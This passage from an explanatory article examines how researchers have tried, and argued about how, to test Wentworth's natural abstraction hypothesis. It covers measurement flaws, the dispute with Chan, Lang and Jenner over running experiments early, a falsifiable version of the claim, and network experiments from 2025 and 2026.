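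A linear network that matched this prediction would confirm that the code works, but not provide evidence that minds converge. Training one could still have exposed a mistake in the 2021 method. In the version of the gear example where the second atom is noisier, the raw singular vector gives X₁ + 2X₂, while a trained network with one hidden unit would learn 2X₁ + X₂. An experimenter might accept the two sums as a match because their correlation is 0.94, but the first carries about 18% less information about the gear's rotation.

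The result also depends on how the experimenter scores the predictions. Take the earlier example of two neighborhoods that share a large quantity, with a standard deviation of a million and a correlation of 0.1, and a small one, with a standard deviation of 1 and a correlation of 0.99. A network with one hidden unit keeps whichever quantity removes more squared error:

| Scoring | Error removed by the large quantity | Error removed by the small quantity |
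|---|---|---|
| Raw variables | 10,000,000,000 | 0.98 |
| Variables rescaled to variance 1 | 0.01 | 0.98 |

With raw variables, the network and the 2021 method would both keep the nearly useless quantity, but the two would agree only because they are sensitive to scale.

The theorem does not apply to nonlinear networks, but part of the problem remains. If all of a network's information about X passes through one layer, and the network predicts the probabilities for Y as well as possible, then that layer determines P(Y | X). The layer must therefore contain the summary, whatever the network's design, so finding the summary there would show only that the network had learned its task.

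An informative test must allow more than one outcome. For example, a layer of 200 linear units with random weights preserves all 109 input variables, so a network with a layer that wide can predict perfectly without discarding anything. The experiment could then test whether training makes the network discard the irrelevant details. Training learners for different purposes, or stopping before their predictions are perfect, would also leave the outcome open.

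### The argument over whether to wait

Chan, Lang and Jenner made the lack of tests one of their main criticisms in *Natural Abstractions* in March 2023. They found it worrying that there had been no major empirical tests almost two years after the announcement, since testing was the original reason for developing the theory. Wentworth had seemed optimistic about running experiments soon in April, September and December 2021. Chan, Lang and Jenner were unsure whether the program was much closer to such tests than it had been two years earlier.

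The critics thought interpretability, the study of what happens inside trained networks, was already making progress on the same question. Different image-recognition networks often develop similar circuits, and language models of many sizes contain components that continue repeated patterns in a text. But the critics also cited results against strong versions of convergence. Li and colleagues (2014) found that some features appeared in one network but not in others. McCoy, Min and Linzen (2019) found that separate training runs of the language model BERT generalized differently. Chughtai, Chan and Nanda (2023) trained networks on a kind of abstract algebra and found different representations even when the networks had the same design and received the data in the same order. These negative results best support the critics' position, because they show that researchers could run tests that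 might count against the hypothesis without first completing a theory of abstraction.

In the appendix, *Overview of John’s writing on natural abstractions*, the critics sketched an experiment of their own on MNIST:

1. Train a model that estimates how probable any given image is.
2. Start with a latent variable that is a complete copy of the image.
3. Compress it as far as possible, while keeping each of the 784 pixels nearly independent of the others once the latent is known.
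4. Check what is left.

The hopeful prediction was that the latent would keep the digit and the handwriting style. If every image showed the same digit, the latent should keep only the style. A companion experiment would repeatedly redraw an image pixel by pixel to see whether it turned into an idealized digit of the same value and style.

Chan, Lang and Jenner acknowledged several difficulties. The mutual information might be too hard to compute, and the model might assign high probability to images that look nothing like digits. The latent could also contain the right information in a form nobody can read, which would be hard to distinguish from failure. Redrawing can also preserve trivial information. In their example, a system contains every variable exactly twice, so all of its information survives. Neighboring pixels in a pen stroke are similarly close to being copies. Even a complete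 success would mainly show that the definitions pick out human concepts, not that learners trained for other purposes have them.

Wentworth liked these ideas and replied in the comments that his own MNIST experiments had been similar, but he defended his priorities. He said he had plenty of evidence for a rough version of the hypothesis, though not all of it was in a form that would persuade others. Until he had worked out the remaining details, he said, it would be hard to tell whether an experiment was measuring the right thing. He ran experiments when they helped him find the right answer, and planned to wait until he had all the pieces before producing an impressive, defensible result.

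Wentworth was also less impressed by interpretability. The critics had argued that if researchers understand a network's inputs and can trace how it transforms them, they can test ideas about what its internal activity means. Wentworth answered that every network is already a fully specified circuit with known inputs, so if that were enough, there would be nothing left to interpret. He said the approach had worked for small, simple circuits such as edge detectors but failed for larger ones, and one of the critics agreed with him about the larger ones. In the 2022 update, Wentworth had argued that researchers need a mathematical account of the structures in the environment before they can match anything in a network to them.

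The 2021 computation supports Wentworth's worry about measurement. It gave the result he expected, but it measured covariance, while the hypothesis was about information. A test on learners based on that computation could have seemed to confirm the hypothesis for the wrong reason.

But the same example is a reason to publish experiments early. Because the 2021 post reported its method and numbers, other people can find the problem and suggest a better measure, which they can't do for the 2022 experiments. Readers of *The Plan* asked which abstractions Wentworth had looked for in the Game of Life and how the calculation had failed, and a description of the failure might have been as useful as a success. The time needed was not much of an obstacle either. In the same update, he estimated that running a computational experiment and exploring the results takes a few days, or a couple of weeks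 at most. He had spent much of the year on conferences and on training new researchers.

His argument is therefore a good reason not to treat an early experiment as a conclusive test of the hypothesis, but a weak reason to leave experiments unpublished. One of the critics replied that people can also fail by thinking constantly about important problems without ever producing a result others can use.

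Another disagreement was over what needed to be proved about learning. A reader of the August 2022 post thought the theory's major missing piece was a proof that abstraction, as Wentworth defined it, is a crucial ingredient of learning. Such a proof might show that learners can acquire models built from these abstractions using a reasonable amount of data, but not if they drop part of the definition. Wentworth thought this was the wrong question, because something can be easy to learn without many kinds of mind converging on it. He agreed that nobody had yet shown such convergence, and expected the pragmascope to settle most of that question by experiment. But the pragmascope depended on the unfinished theory, so the main evidence about learners had to wait for the theory.

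### Which result would count against the hypothesis

A later post, *Abstractions are not Natural*, prompted Wentworth to be more specific about failure than he had been in 2021. The post describes a game on a six-by-six grid of black and white pixels. The player moves a cursor to flip pixels and scores a point for each black pixel in the top half and each white pixel in the bottom half. A learner with little memory would probably form the concepts "top half" and "bottom half", but one with plenty of memory could learn a separate rule for each of the 36 pixels. A learner that scored points for a white outer rim and a black central square would have no use for either concept. The post concludes that learners share concepts almost entirely because they are alike.

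Wentworth replied that learners do not need similar goals or constraints to converge, and that a failure to converge despite such differences would be one of the clearest ways to falsify the hypothesis. He limited this claim to learners whose goals reward fairly general abilities and that actually acquire those abilities. Weaker learners may use only some of the natural abstractions. The claim is falsifiable, though an experimenter would have to decide what counts as "general" before seeing the results.

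The pixel game doesn't meet the condition. Its starting colors are random, so no pixel gives information about any other, and the player can see them all. The grid therefore has no natural latent that a learner could fail to learn.

A small change would make it a fair test. Suppose two hidden coin flips set the usual color of each half, each pixel has its half's usual color 90% of the time, and some pixels are hidden from the player. Nine visible pixels from one half are enough to identify its usual color with an error of about 0.1%. The player scoring points for the rim and the center would then have a reason to keep track of the two halves, although its goal isn't defined in terms of them. But it could also guess each hidden pixel from three visible neighbors in the same half, and would be right about 88% of the time instead of 90%. Since a learner could do nearly as well without the abstraction,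 examining the learner's internals would be informative whether or not the abstraction was there.

### Work on trained networks since 2025

By 2025, Wentworth had moved partway toward the critics' approach. *The Plan* (2025) divides the work into two parts. The "territory-first" part is a search for the properties of a physical system that make an abstraction suit it. For example, chaos makes energy a suitable abstraction for a gas. The "mind-first" part starts with a neural network trained on real-world data.

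No published experiment appears to have trained ordinary networks in an environment with known natural latents and measured the mediation and redundancy errors of what they learned.

*Natural latent maximizes sum of mutual information with each observable* proposes a goal that a program could optimize more easily than those two conditions. The program looks for a small latent that maximizes the sum of the information it gives about each part. In the earlier example of two dealers who secretly agree on a color, the color gives one bit about each card and takes one bit to store. The exact first card gives 5.7 bits about itself and one about the other card, but takes 5.7 bits to store. If the score adds one point for each bit of information and subtracts between one and two points for each stored bit, the color scores higher than the exact card, both cards together or nothing. With a smaller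 penalty the program keeps irrelevant details, and with a larger one it keeps nothing. This could help someone compute the known answer for a test, but a network trained on this goal would not show what networks learn when they aren't trained to find natural latents.

Two experiments from 2026 studied related questions in small networks. *How are linear representations learned?* (2026) trained image networks on computer-generated scenes in which shape and color each took one of two values, while other features, such as the object's size and the color of the walls, varied at random. It used 1,000 examples per class and repeated the training 20 times with different random starting points. By the paper's measure, the last layer represented shape and color more abstractly in deeper networks, and less abstractly when the initial weights were larger. How a network represents known latents therefore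 depends partly on its design and initial weights, even in the same environment, so a convergence test would need to vary both.

*Unsupervised Causal Abstractions Discovery* (2026) comes closer to Wentworth's original plan for a program that finds abstractions by itself. Its method extracts high-level factors from a network's activity without an expert proposing them first. In a small network trained on a divisibility problem, the extracted factors matched one expected concept with an average correlation of 0.80. The correlations for two other expected concepts were 0.55 and 0.32, and those for negative controls were at most 0.14. According to the paper, the low correlations are hard to interpret because the network may have solved the problem in another way, for example with a shortcut that works only for numbers up to a million. Wentworth's warning about measurement applies here, but other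 researchers can use the results to look for such a shortcut.

Interpretability research has also continued to find familiar structure inside networks. *The World Inside Neural Networks*, from the interpretability company Goodfire, collects findings that internal representations mirror relationships in the outside world, including those among numbers, days of the week and months of the year. These findings fit the critics' view that the field could make progress without a finished theory. They are weaker evidence that the world itself imposes the concepts, because language models learn from text by people who already divide the year into months.
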